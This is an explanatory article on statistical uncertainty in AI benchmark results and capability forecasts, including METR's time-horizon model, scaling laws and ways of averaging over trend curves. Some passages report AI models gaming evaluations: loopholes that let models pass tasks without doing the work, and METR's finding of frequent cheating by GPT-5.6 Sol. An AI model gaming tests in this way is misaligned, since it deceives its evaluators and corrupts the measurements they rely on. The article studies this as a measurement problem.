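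Estimating the effect of grouping from the test itself fails when the test has few groups. On the ten-template version of the maths test, intervals that ignored the groups contained the right answer 51% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. On a programming test drawn from a single repository, intervals from the same method never contained the right answer, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from only one. Qiu got much closer to 95% on both benchmarks by widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation estimated beforehand from other results. This worked for single attempts, but the intervals were still too narrow when a model got 16 attempts at each problem and needed only one success.

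### Small tests

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommends using it for tests with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that evaluators increasingly rely on small, specialised benchmarks, where the approximation fails. For example, if a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, p is 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

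One alternative they recommend is the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 of its own standard errors. With z for 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Interval from the bell curve | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
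| 160 of 200 | 74.5% to 85.5% | 73.9% to 85.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested a close relative of that interval in simulations, where it contained the true value only 72% of the time with 15 questions and 91% with 100. On real evaluation data, those rates were 86% and 95%. The Wilson interval's rate stayed near 95% in both the simulations and the real data, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that it fell as low as 89%, with 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%.

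Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method is normally good enough when its assumptions hold. They don't say how many questions are enough to use it safely, and argue that nobody needs such a number because the alternatives are just as easy to compute. That seems right, though for tests of a hundred tasks or more, the choice of interval matters less than the grouping of the tasks. An interval that covers 92.5% instead of 95% is about 9% too narrow, while ignoring the families of five in the earlier example makes the interval 42% too narrow. Small tests with grouped questions are the worst case. In their simulations, even the usual correction for groups gave too little coverage on these tests, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly reached the right coverage at every sample size.

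Small samples are a particular problem for forecasters when scores are near the top of a benchmark. For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error in log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 200 tasks, this error is 0.18 for a score of 80% and 0.51 for a score of 98%, even though the error in percentage points is only about a third as large at 98%. The newest models usually have the highest scores, so forecasters extrapolate from the least certain points.

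### METR's model, step by step

As METR described its time-horizon model in March 2026, the probability that an AI model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The 50% horizon is h, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same formula is easier to read as odds: the odds of success are (h/t)^β. A task as long as the horizon has odds of 1, or a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so

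80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours with a slope of 1 and 45 minutes with a slope of 0.5. The next table shows the success rates for both slopes.

| Task length | Slope 1 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 96% |
| 45 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% | 33% |

METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model by finding the pair of values that makes the recorded successes and failures most probable. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and the largest family has 20 tasks. To stop large families from dominating the estimate, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four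 single-task families.

The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. This method draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks in the same way, recomputes the weights and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the spread of the fitted horizons gives the interval. Because the bootstrap resamples whole families, the interval accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

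A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that the measurements can't reveal a trend over short periods because such intervals overlap even for models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and the much later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The width of the intervals is a problem, but overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. Each interval includes the uncertainty from drawing a new set of tasks, whereas both models attempted largely the same tasks, so an easy set would have helped both.

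The better test works on the difference between the two models task by task. Miller gives its standard error as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose one model scores 80% and another 86% on the same 200 independent tasks, and the correlation between their results is r = 0.5. If we treat the results as separate samples, the difference is 6 points, give or take 7.3. Pairing the results by task reduces that margin to 5.2 points, so the range no longer includes zero.

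When METR moved to new software for running its evaluations, it measured OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same tasks with both systems. The horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes with the new (2.8 to 12.4). The intervals mostly overlap, but a paired test across tasks found a statistically significant difference in scores, which METR attributes to the scaffold.

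### Letting the results set the difficulty

METR's model assumes that two tasks of the same length are equally hard for an AI system. An item response model drops that assumption and estimates the difficulty of each task from the results, together with the ability of each model. In a common version, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. With a discrimination of 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. Because only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves the chances the same, so the analyst has to fix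 the zero point by convention.

METR's formula is a restricted form of this one. Ability is ln h, difficulty is ln t, and the slope varies by AI model instead of by task. METR considers it reasonable to use separate difficulties, task-specific slopes or a fully Bayesian model, but has not made these changes. Jonas Moss has fitted a Bayesian model of this kind to METR's data.

NIST applied a related method, a generalized linear mixed model, to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. That may mean that people and language models find different things hard, or that the labels were wrong. Either explanation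 is a reason for caution about time horizons, because their difficulty scale comes entirely from people.

The NIST analysis also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on logic problems that asked whether an argument is valid. Compared with the logic problems, results on the table problems were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add questions to the table set and repeat attempts on the logic set.

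The extra flexibility requires more data. An item response model of METR's suite would have to estimate at least one number for each of about 230 tasks, using results from only about two dozen AI models. In simulations that Costa cites, such estimates and the rankings based on them were unstable when the sample of models was small or clustered. Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but METR can obtain it without running any AI models.

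### How far METR's choices move the answer

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its statistical model and then examined how much other choices mattered. The code had included an unwanted regularization term, a penalty on steep slopes, in every fit, which slightly flattened all the curves. For strong models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty had inflated their horizons. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

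The rest of METR's study focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.6. Few tasks in the suite take longer than 12 hours and none takes more than 30, so the curve beyond 12 hours depends heavily on results for shorter tasks.

When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change strictly improved the model's record. This happens because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail them. A failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 3.0 for a failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 20. A few such unlikely failures are enough to make a flatter curve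 the best fit, and that curve crosses 50% later. Without them, the fitted curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to over two hours.

METR then tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. Others gave all AI models the same slope or assumed no formula at all. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

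METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the other families and predicting the results on the missing one. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because similar tasks would have stayed in. The logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best, though several others, including the standard model, came close. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a similar near-tie between an S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0 and 100% for scores on whole benchmarks. If all models do share one slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two published trends differ only by a constant factor. The test can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, because there are no tasks that long to leave out.

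The choice of tasks had a larger effect on Opus 4.6. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could in principle have trained on it. On the private tasks alone, the model's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the change is no more than 5 to 10%. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them, with the success rate on one rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. If so, the drop indicates how precise the suite is at the top end and is little evidence of memorization.

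The task lengths contain errors, which the published intervals leave out. METR compared people who did the same task and estimates that 80% of single timings fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length. For tasks where a researcher guessed the length, the factor is 4. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest tasks are likely to be ranked there partly because someone overestimated their length, which probably inflates the longest horizons.

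METR tried two corrections. Capping every task length at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. For the other correction, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), METR added random errors of various sizes to the task lengths and refitted the model to 200 altered datasets for each size. It then measured how the horizon grew with the amount of noise and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes implies that doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the noise means dividing by 1.57. Across the altered datasets, the effect ranged from no change to an increase of 150%, so METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere between zero and 60%.

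| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard model, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Short tasks all counted as successes | about 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| SIMEX, all tasks | 7 h 38 min |
| SIMEX, all tasks, one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min |
| SIMEX, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min |

METR points out that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the published interval, and it considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. The choices are more worrying for a forecaster fitting a trend than for someone estimating Opus 4.6 alone, because most of the alternatives shift estimates in the same direction and affect the newest models most. Noise in the task lengths made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would lower the end of the trend, leave the beginning largely unchanged and reduce the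 slope. For Opus 4.6 alone, the SIMEX correction is 0.65 doublings, or 2.6 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

### Errors that no interval shows

A bootstrap can only resample the tasks and scores that exist. If a task has an impossible requirement or a scoring program that rejects correct solutions, it has the same fault in every resample that includes it.

Such faults are common even in carefully built suites. When METR revised its original 170 tasks, it removed 15 and redefined another 40, altering about a third of the suite in total. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Costa's record of changes to leading benchmarks also includes corrections and evidence of contamination (test questions that reached a model's training data).

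Broken tasks distort a trend most when models are good. Suppose 5% of the tasks on a benchmark are impossible to pass. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 76%, and a later one that solves 99% of them scores 94%. The real improvement is 3.2 in log-odds, but the improvement in scores is only 1.6, so a forecaster sees a slowdown that the benchmark created. Loopholes instead inflate the scores of models that find them. Item response models can help find both kinds of fault, for example by flagging questions that strong models fail and weak ones pass. NIST suggests using estimated difficulties to identify problem questions. METR gives sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, since a single faulty task could outweigh many sound ones at that level.

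Sometimes a measurement depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the trade publication R&D World, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to check for cheating. Its standard rule, which determined the result in this case, is to count a cheating attempt as a failure.

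| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. The interval around 11.3 hours ends far below 270 hours because it covers only how the result might vary with other tasks and attempts under the same scoring rule.

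None of the three rules is obviously correct. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no loophole. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is very wide.

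METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. To judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, it also relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A forecaster who adds that judgement to the trend data is partly using the trend as evidence for itself.

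## How can the error bars on a future trend be derived?

The intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 or for a 200-task benchmark describe AI models that have already been tested. A forecast needs an interval for a score that hasn't been measured yet. To calculate one, the forecaster needs both past data and an assumption about how scores arise, for example that each new score is the value on a straight trend line plus a random error. An error bar is theoretically motivated if it follows mathematically from such an assumption.

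### The interval around a straight line

Suppose a forecaster has n scores, converts them to log-odds and fits a line against date by least squares. Assume that the scores scatter around the true line independently of one another, and that the scatter follows a bell curve whose spread stays the same over time. The estimated variance of the scatter, s², is the sum of the squared distances from the fitted line, divided by n − 2. The textbook formula for the variance of the error in predicting one new score at date x₀ is

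s² × (1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here x̄ is the average date in the data, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the dates from that average. The 1 allows for the scatter of the new score, and 1/n allows for uncertainty about the height of the line. The last term allows for uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the forecast date's distance from x̄.

In this invented example, the best score on a benchmark starts at 12% and rises to 20%, 25%, 40% and 50% at half-year intervals. In log-odds, these scores are −1.99, −1.39, −1.10, −0.41 and 0. The line fitted to them rises by 0.99 a year, and the residual standard error, s, is 0.098. One year after the last score, the line reaches 1.01, which converts to a score of 73%.

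The average date is one year after the first score and the forecast date is three years after the first score, so the two dates are 2 years apart. Sxx is 2.5, so the bracket in the formula is 1 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. The standard error of the prediction is 0.098 × √2.8, or 0.164.

| What the interval allows for | Margin in log-odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of single scores | 1.96 × 0.098 = 0.19 | 69% to 77% |
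| Scatter and uncertainty in the line | 1.96 × 0.164 = 0.32 | 67% to 79% |
| Both, and the small sample | 3.18 × 0.164 = 0.52 | 62% to 82% |

The last row replaces the usual 1.96 with 3.18, a value from Student's t-distribution, because s is only an estimate of the scatter. The correction is large because five scores give only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval for the true scatter runs from 0.06 to 0.37.

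The forecaster can use the same band to forecast when scores will reach a given level, by finding the months in which the band contains that level. The line reaches 80% about 17 months after the last score, and the 95% band contains 80% from month 10 to month 25.

The errors may not be independent, because every AI model took the same tasks. If the benchmark has 200 independent tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score an error of at least 0.14 in log-odds, which is more than the whole scatter around this line. The scatter can be smaller than this error because an easy set of tasks shifts the whole line without adding scatter. This means s² doesn't include this error, so the range of 62% to 82% applies to scores on this benchmark, not to the ability to do such tasks in general.

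The maximum score is also an assumption. For example, if 10% of the questions have wrong answer keys, so no model can score above 90%, the forecaster divides each score by 0.9 before taking log-odds and multiplies the forecast by 0.9 afterwards.

| | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of the five scores from the curve | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Forecast after one year | 73% | 70% |
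| Forecast after two years | 88% | 82% |
| 95% range after two years | 79% to 94% | 75% to 86% |
| When the curve reaches 90% | after 2.2 years | never |

Both curves fit the five scores equally well. Neither 95% range accounts for uncertainty about the ceiling, so a forecaster who publishes either one is in effect claiming to know where the ceiling is.

### Curved scaling laws

A scaling law usually has three or four fitted numbers, and they don't combine as simply as the height and slope of a line. The standard approach is to work out how much the prediction changes when each fitted number changes slightly. The list of these sensitivities is the Jacobian, J. The variance of the predicted value is then

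Jᵀ × Cov × J

where Cov is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each fitted number and the extent to which their errors move together. For a straight line, this gives s² × (1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx), the earlier formula without the 1.

In another invented example, a model's error rate is 0.10 + 0.40 × C^(−0.2), where C is compute in multiples of the smallest model's. At C = 100 the error rate is 25.9%. Raising the floor from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the prediction by 1 point, and raising the exponent from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers it by about 1.5 points. If 0.01 and 0.02 are the standard errors of the floor and the exponent, the two errors are independent and 0.40 is known exactly, then the prediction has a standard error of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8 points. In a real fit the errors are rarely independent, because a higher floor combined with a larger exponent fits the data almost as well. If their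 correlation is 0.9, the standard error drops to 0.7 points. A forecaster therefore needs the correlations between the fitted numbers, as well as their separate errors, to calculate the interval.

In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) used this method for CLIP and MaMMUT, two types of model that link pictures and text. They fitted a scaling law to models trained on up to 3 billion image-text pairs, then predicted how often models trained on 12.8 billion pairs would classify pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

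| Model | Predicted accuracy | 95% interval | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.6% | 78.8% to 80.4% | 79.2% |
| MaMMUT | 82.0% | 81.5% to 82.6% | 80.3% |

The team points to the CLIP result as a successful test. The MaMMUT figure, from a model the team trained and released itself, falls 1.2 points below the bottom of the interval. Both large models saw the same 1.4 billion pairs about nine times, whereas the predictions assume little or no repetition. The team says this repetition may be why the CLIP prediction was slightly high, and it may also explain the MaMMUT miss.

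The intervals were also bound to be narrow, because they are confidence intervals for the curve and leave out the scatter of individual models around it (the missing 1). The fit used only the best model at each level of compute, so even the scatter around this curve would understate how much ordinary training runs differ.

The Jacobian method assumes that the curve changes linearly with each fitted parameter. This is reasonable when the errors are small, but not when the data barely determine a parameter such as the floor or exponent. Simulation, the method used for the *AI 2027* intervals, avoids this approximation. If the forecaster also adds random scatter to each simulated result, simulation gives a prediction interval.

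### Pooling many models and benchmarks

The interval from five scores was wide partly because those scores were the only data used to estimate the scatter. A forecaster can also use data from other models and benchmarks, if a statistical model specifies what they have in common.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, pooled 285 open models from 170 families, with scores on 12 benchmarks. A family here is a set of models that share a design and a training procedure but differ in size. A latent variable is a quantity that researchers can't observe and have to infer from its effects. In this case the latent variables are four skills, which the team tied to benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. A model's level in each skill is

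skill = family effect + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(size) log(tokens)

The family effect represents how much skill a developer gets from given resources. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four skills, which produce an expected score μ between the guessing rate and 100%. Actual scores scatter around μ with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where each benchmark has its own φ.

For mathematics, the coefficient was 0.77 for training tokens and 0.43 for model size, while for common sense it was 0.38 for tokens and 0.84 for size. The standard errors were all below 0.09, too small for sampling error to explain the difference. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ predictably, depending on how the developer divided it between training tokens and model size, and a single compute axis leaves this out.

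To predict a model's score, the team draws a set of coefficients from their estimated distribution and a family effect that is plausible given the family's smaller models. These give a value of μ, and the team then draws a score from the scatter around it. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores is the prediction interval. The team tested this on about ten models, including Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, by leaving them out of the fit but keeping smaller models from their families. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. A family with no tested models would be harder to predict, since its effect could lie anywhere in the range of all families.

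Most intervals were narrow, except those for GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories. Scores on these two do not rise consistently with model size. Cai and colleagues found that the width came mainly from the scatter around the expected score, and much less from error in the estimated coefficients. If μ is 35%, for example, the formula gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points for a φ of 200 and 10.4 points for a φ of 20 (both values of φ are invented). Data from more models would give a more precise estimate of φ but would not make it larger. To narrow the interval, a forecaster has to find out what else affects those scores.

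### The size of the next record

Sometimes a forecaster has only a list of successive records, with no data on model size or compute. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) developed a statistical model for this case using video game speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a game as fast as possible and a public website keeps the dated records. The study's 25 game categories had 1,731 records in total, whereas the longest series among its AI benchmarks had only 13 improvements.

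Improvements in speedrunning shrink as records accumulate, and their average size follows a power law. For AI benchmarks the corresponding formula is

ln(improvement in log-odds) = α + β ln(t) + random error

where t counts the improvements so far. It is a random-effects model, which means that each benchmark has its own α but all the α's come from one bell curve. A benchmark with three records can thus borrow from the rest. In speedrunning this borrowing helped most when each category had only a few records. With 30 records in each, separate fits did slightly better.

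Erdil and Sevilla fitted the formula to 254 AI benchmarks, using results up to November 2021, and found an average α of −1.55 and a β of −0.57. Suppose the best accuracy on an average benchmark is 80% and the next record will be its eighth improvement. The median improvement is e^(−1.55) × 8^(−0.57), or 0.065 in log-odds, which would raise the record to 81.0%. The random error has a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so the top of the 95% range for the improvement is about 54 times the bottom (e⁴). The next record would then be between 80.1% and 86.6%.

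The forecast is useful even though its range is wide and lopsided. When the last improvement on every benchmark was held back, the formula predicted it with a mean absolute error of 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. A version with exponential instead of power-law shrinkage had an error of 10.8%, and the data were insufficient to determine which version is right. The fitted errors also imply that about one improvement in 50 is ten times larger than recent ones.

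The interval applies to the next record, whenever it comes. A forecast for a specific date also needs the waiting time between records, which was modelled only for speedrunning. In that case, the combined method had a mean error of 3.2% eight weeks ahead, compared with 4.0% for assuming no change.

They left trend breaks out of the model. Some speedrunning records had fallen slowly for a long time and then suddenly began to fall faster, but only a few of the 25 series showed such a break and none showed two, which was too few to test any model of when breaks occur. The model also has no ceiling below 100%. With β above −1, the improvements in log-odds add up without limit, so predicted accuracy on every benchmark eventually approaches 100%. They took the β value of −0.57 as weak evidence that AI benchmark scores were far from the best possible, but they suspected that most benchmarks have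 a ceiling below 100% and expected the pattern to change near it.

### Four curves through METR's data

METR's time horizons have no built-in ceiling, but forecasts based on them depend just as much on the choice of curve. Jonas Moss examined this dependence in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. He fitted METR's results with an item response model that lets a task's difficulty differ from what its length suggests, and tried four curves for how the ability of AI models grows over time. A straight line means that horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic makes growth accelerate. A power law can accelerate or slow down, depending on its exponent, and a saturating curve levels off.

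Moss compared the curves by how well they predicted individual results left out of the fit. Their total scores differed by at most about six points, and their stated success probabilities matched the outcomes almost equally well, so he treats the four as tied. Their forecasts are far apart. The table gives the dates when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years. (He uses 125 years as an example of a threshold for fully automated coding.)

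| Curve | One month: mean and 95% interval | 125 years: mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

For the one-month horizon, the average dates of the three rising curves fall within ten months of each other. For the 125-year horizon, the straight line and the quadratic each give an average date outside the other's interval. A reader who saw only one of these two rows would get a precise-looking interval that excludes the average date from an equally good fit.

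When Moss estimated the power law's exponent from the data, the estimates favoured acceleration, and he concludes that growth slower than exponential has no support within that family of curves. The saturating curve, which belongs to another family, fits just as well. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, like one branch of the *AI 2027* model. In a Bayesian analysis, the forecaster starts with a prior, a distribution of beliefs about an unknown quantity, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. For the date when the curve becomes infinite, the posterior was almost the same as the prior, so an interval for that date based on these data would almost entirely reflect the forecaster's prior.

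Moss says all his intervals are too narrow. He treats the human time for each task as known, although it is often an average of two or three people's times and sometimes a guess. The public data don't include the individual times, so he couldn't estimate the error, and he warns that it could matter a great deal. He also assumes that the trend follows a single smooth curve, but when he added METR's older results, a kink appeared that no such curve fit well. A METR researcher who commented on the post thought the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss refitted the curves and found that they still fit about equally well.

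### The argument over 80% horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. This claim depends on what an 80% chance of success means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose an AI model succeeds 99% of the time on the easier half of one-hour tasks and 40% of the time on the harder half. A task halfway between the two on the log-odds scale has a success rate of 89%, which Moss calls the typical rate. A task picked at random has a success rate of 69.5%, the plain average, which he calls the marginal rate. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because success can't rise much above 99%. When the typical rate is 50%, these effects cancel and the two rates are equal.

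The marginal rate is the one that matters to someone who wants to delegate whatever one-hour task comes up next. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's straight-line fit gives a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR published a figure of 15 minutes, which Moss at first took for an estimate of the typical horizon.

The METR researcher disagreed. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, easy and hard together, so a wide spread in difficulty automatically flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. METR's figure should therefore be close to the marginal horizon. Moss withdrew the claim that METR calculates the typical horizon, but still thought that METR's figure matched neither definition, because METR never explicitly averages over the spread in difficulty.

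A statistician who does some work with METR agreed that the marginal definition is the right one. However, his own Bayesian version of the time-horizon model gave 80% horizons for the best models about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. He guessed that the difference came from tasks whose lengths nobody had measured. If a researcher guesses two hours for a task that really takes twenty minutes, and an AI model solves it easily, it looks like an unusually easy two-hour task. Moss's model counts such errors as real differences in difficulty, which widens the spread and shortens the marginal horizon. The statistician's model treated measured and guessed lengths separately.

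The objection is strong because the lengths of the longest tasks are mostly guesses. Moss accepted that it could explain the gap and wrote that, for 80% horizons, the prior may determine the result until more human timings are available. In his summary, he says the effect on forecast dates is no more than about a year. That fits his accelerating curves, but on the straight line his own results move the date for a one-month horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month delay is what we would expect from a 26-fold drop in the horizon (4.7 doublings) if horizons double every 4.3 months.

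### One series, three doubling times

A forecaster who chooses a straight line must still decide where it starts, and METR's January 2026 figures show how much that matters. The last column shows when each trend, extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in the same release, would reach a working month of 167 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to 167 hours |
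|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 21 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 15 months |

(METR's correction of March 2026 would lengthen the shorter doubling times somewhat.)

Moss's straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, or about 113 to 155 days. That interval contains neither 89 days nor 196 days. It is a fair measure of uncertainty if one is certain that a single constant rate applied throughout his data, but it does not account for uncertainty about the choice of window.

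The choice of start date for fitting a trend implies an assumption about whether the trend has changed. Starting in 2024 assumes that the process changed around then and that older models are now irrelevant, while starting in 2019 assumes that the recent speed-up is a temporary deviation. A shorter window keeps out-of-date models from distorting the slope but makes the estimate much less precise. The standard error of the slope is s/√Sxx, where s is the residual standard deviation and Sxx is the sum of squared distances from the average date. If new models appear at a steady pace, halving the window halves both the number of points and their distances from the average date, so Sxx falls to an eighth and the standard error grows by a factor of 2.8.

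The formula also assumes that the window was fixed in advance. If a forecaster sees a bend in the graph at 2024 and starts the line there, the interval doesn't account for the search that produced the starting point. Some apparent bends are due to chance, so a forecaster who always starts at the latest one will sometimes mistake chance for a new trend. A better method is to include the date of the bend in the statistical model as another unknown. Moss considered fitting a line with a bend at about the release of OpenAI's o1, but the data he first used didn't go back far enough. When he later added older AI models, he left the bend out because the fits take so long to run.

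### Averaging over curves

If several curves fit equally well, the forecaster can give each a weight and combine their forecasts. The variance of the combination has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the curves + variance between their means

We can forecast the date of the 125-year horizon by giving equal weight to Moss's straight line and his quadratic. If we treat their intervals as coming from normal distributions, the standard deviations are about 7 and 11 months, and the average variance within the two forecasts is 89 squared months. The means are 31 months apart, or 15.5 months either side of the midpoint, so the variance between them is 240. The total variance is 329, which gives a standard deviation of 18 months. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from not knowing which curve is right. More precise measurements that narrow each curve's own interval would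 reduce only the rest.

The 95% range of this combination runs from roughly late 2028 to mid-2033. It depends on the weight given to each curve, and the data can't determine the weights when the curves fit equally well. In Moss's words, "Your priors rule here." He gives the example of someone who believes in accelerating growth and splits all the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. Someone who puts a fifth of the weight on the saturating curve gets at least an 18% or 19% chance that the horizon never reaches 125 years. The 95% range then has no upper end, and there is no average date. Such a forecaster should report the median and the probability of "never" separately.

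Averaging thus turns an invisible choice of curve into visible weights, which other people can replace with their own.

### Breaks that lie beyond the data

A bend that has not happened yet may have left no trace in the data. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) offers a formula that makes this precise. It joins several power laws smoothly. With a single break it reads

y = c + a × x^(−b) × (1 + (x/k)^(1/w))^(−dw)

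Here y is the error, x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or data, and c is the floor. The error falls with exponent b when x is well below the break at k, where the last bracket is close to 1, and with exponent b + d when x is well above it. The width w determines how gradual the change is.

Suppose b is 0.1, d is 0.4 and the floor is zero. The table shows how far the error lies below what the first power law alone would predict.

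| Position | Sharp break (w = 0.2) | Gradual break (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times below the break | nothing measurable | 0.4% lower |
| 2 times below the break | 0.2% lower | 15% lower |
| 10 times above the break | 60% lower | 62% lower |

Forecasters can't detect a sharp break in a trend until their data have almost reached it, whereas careful measurement can reveal a gradual one earlier. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* concludes that, for sufficiently sharp breaks, perfect extrapolation requires data up to some minimum scale, even with unlimited training runs at smaller scales. In one experiment, models learned to add four-digit numbers, and their error began to fall faster at a training set of about 415 examples. The paper's formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs well past the break, with at least 720 examples.

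The paper also notes that data points from before a sharp break are often useless for extrapolating beyond it, though they help in some cases. This supports the short window in METR's series if the change around 2024 was a real break.

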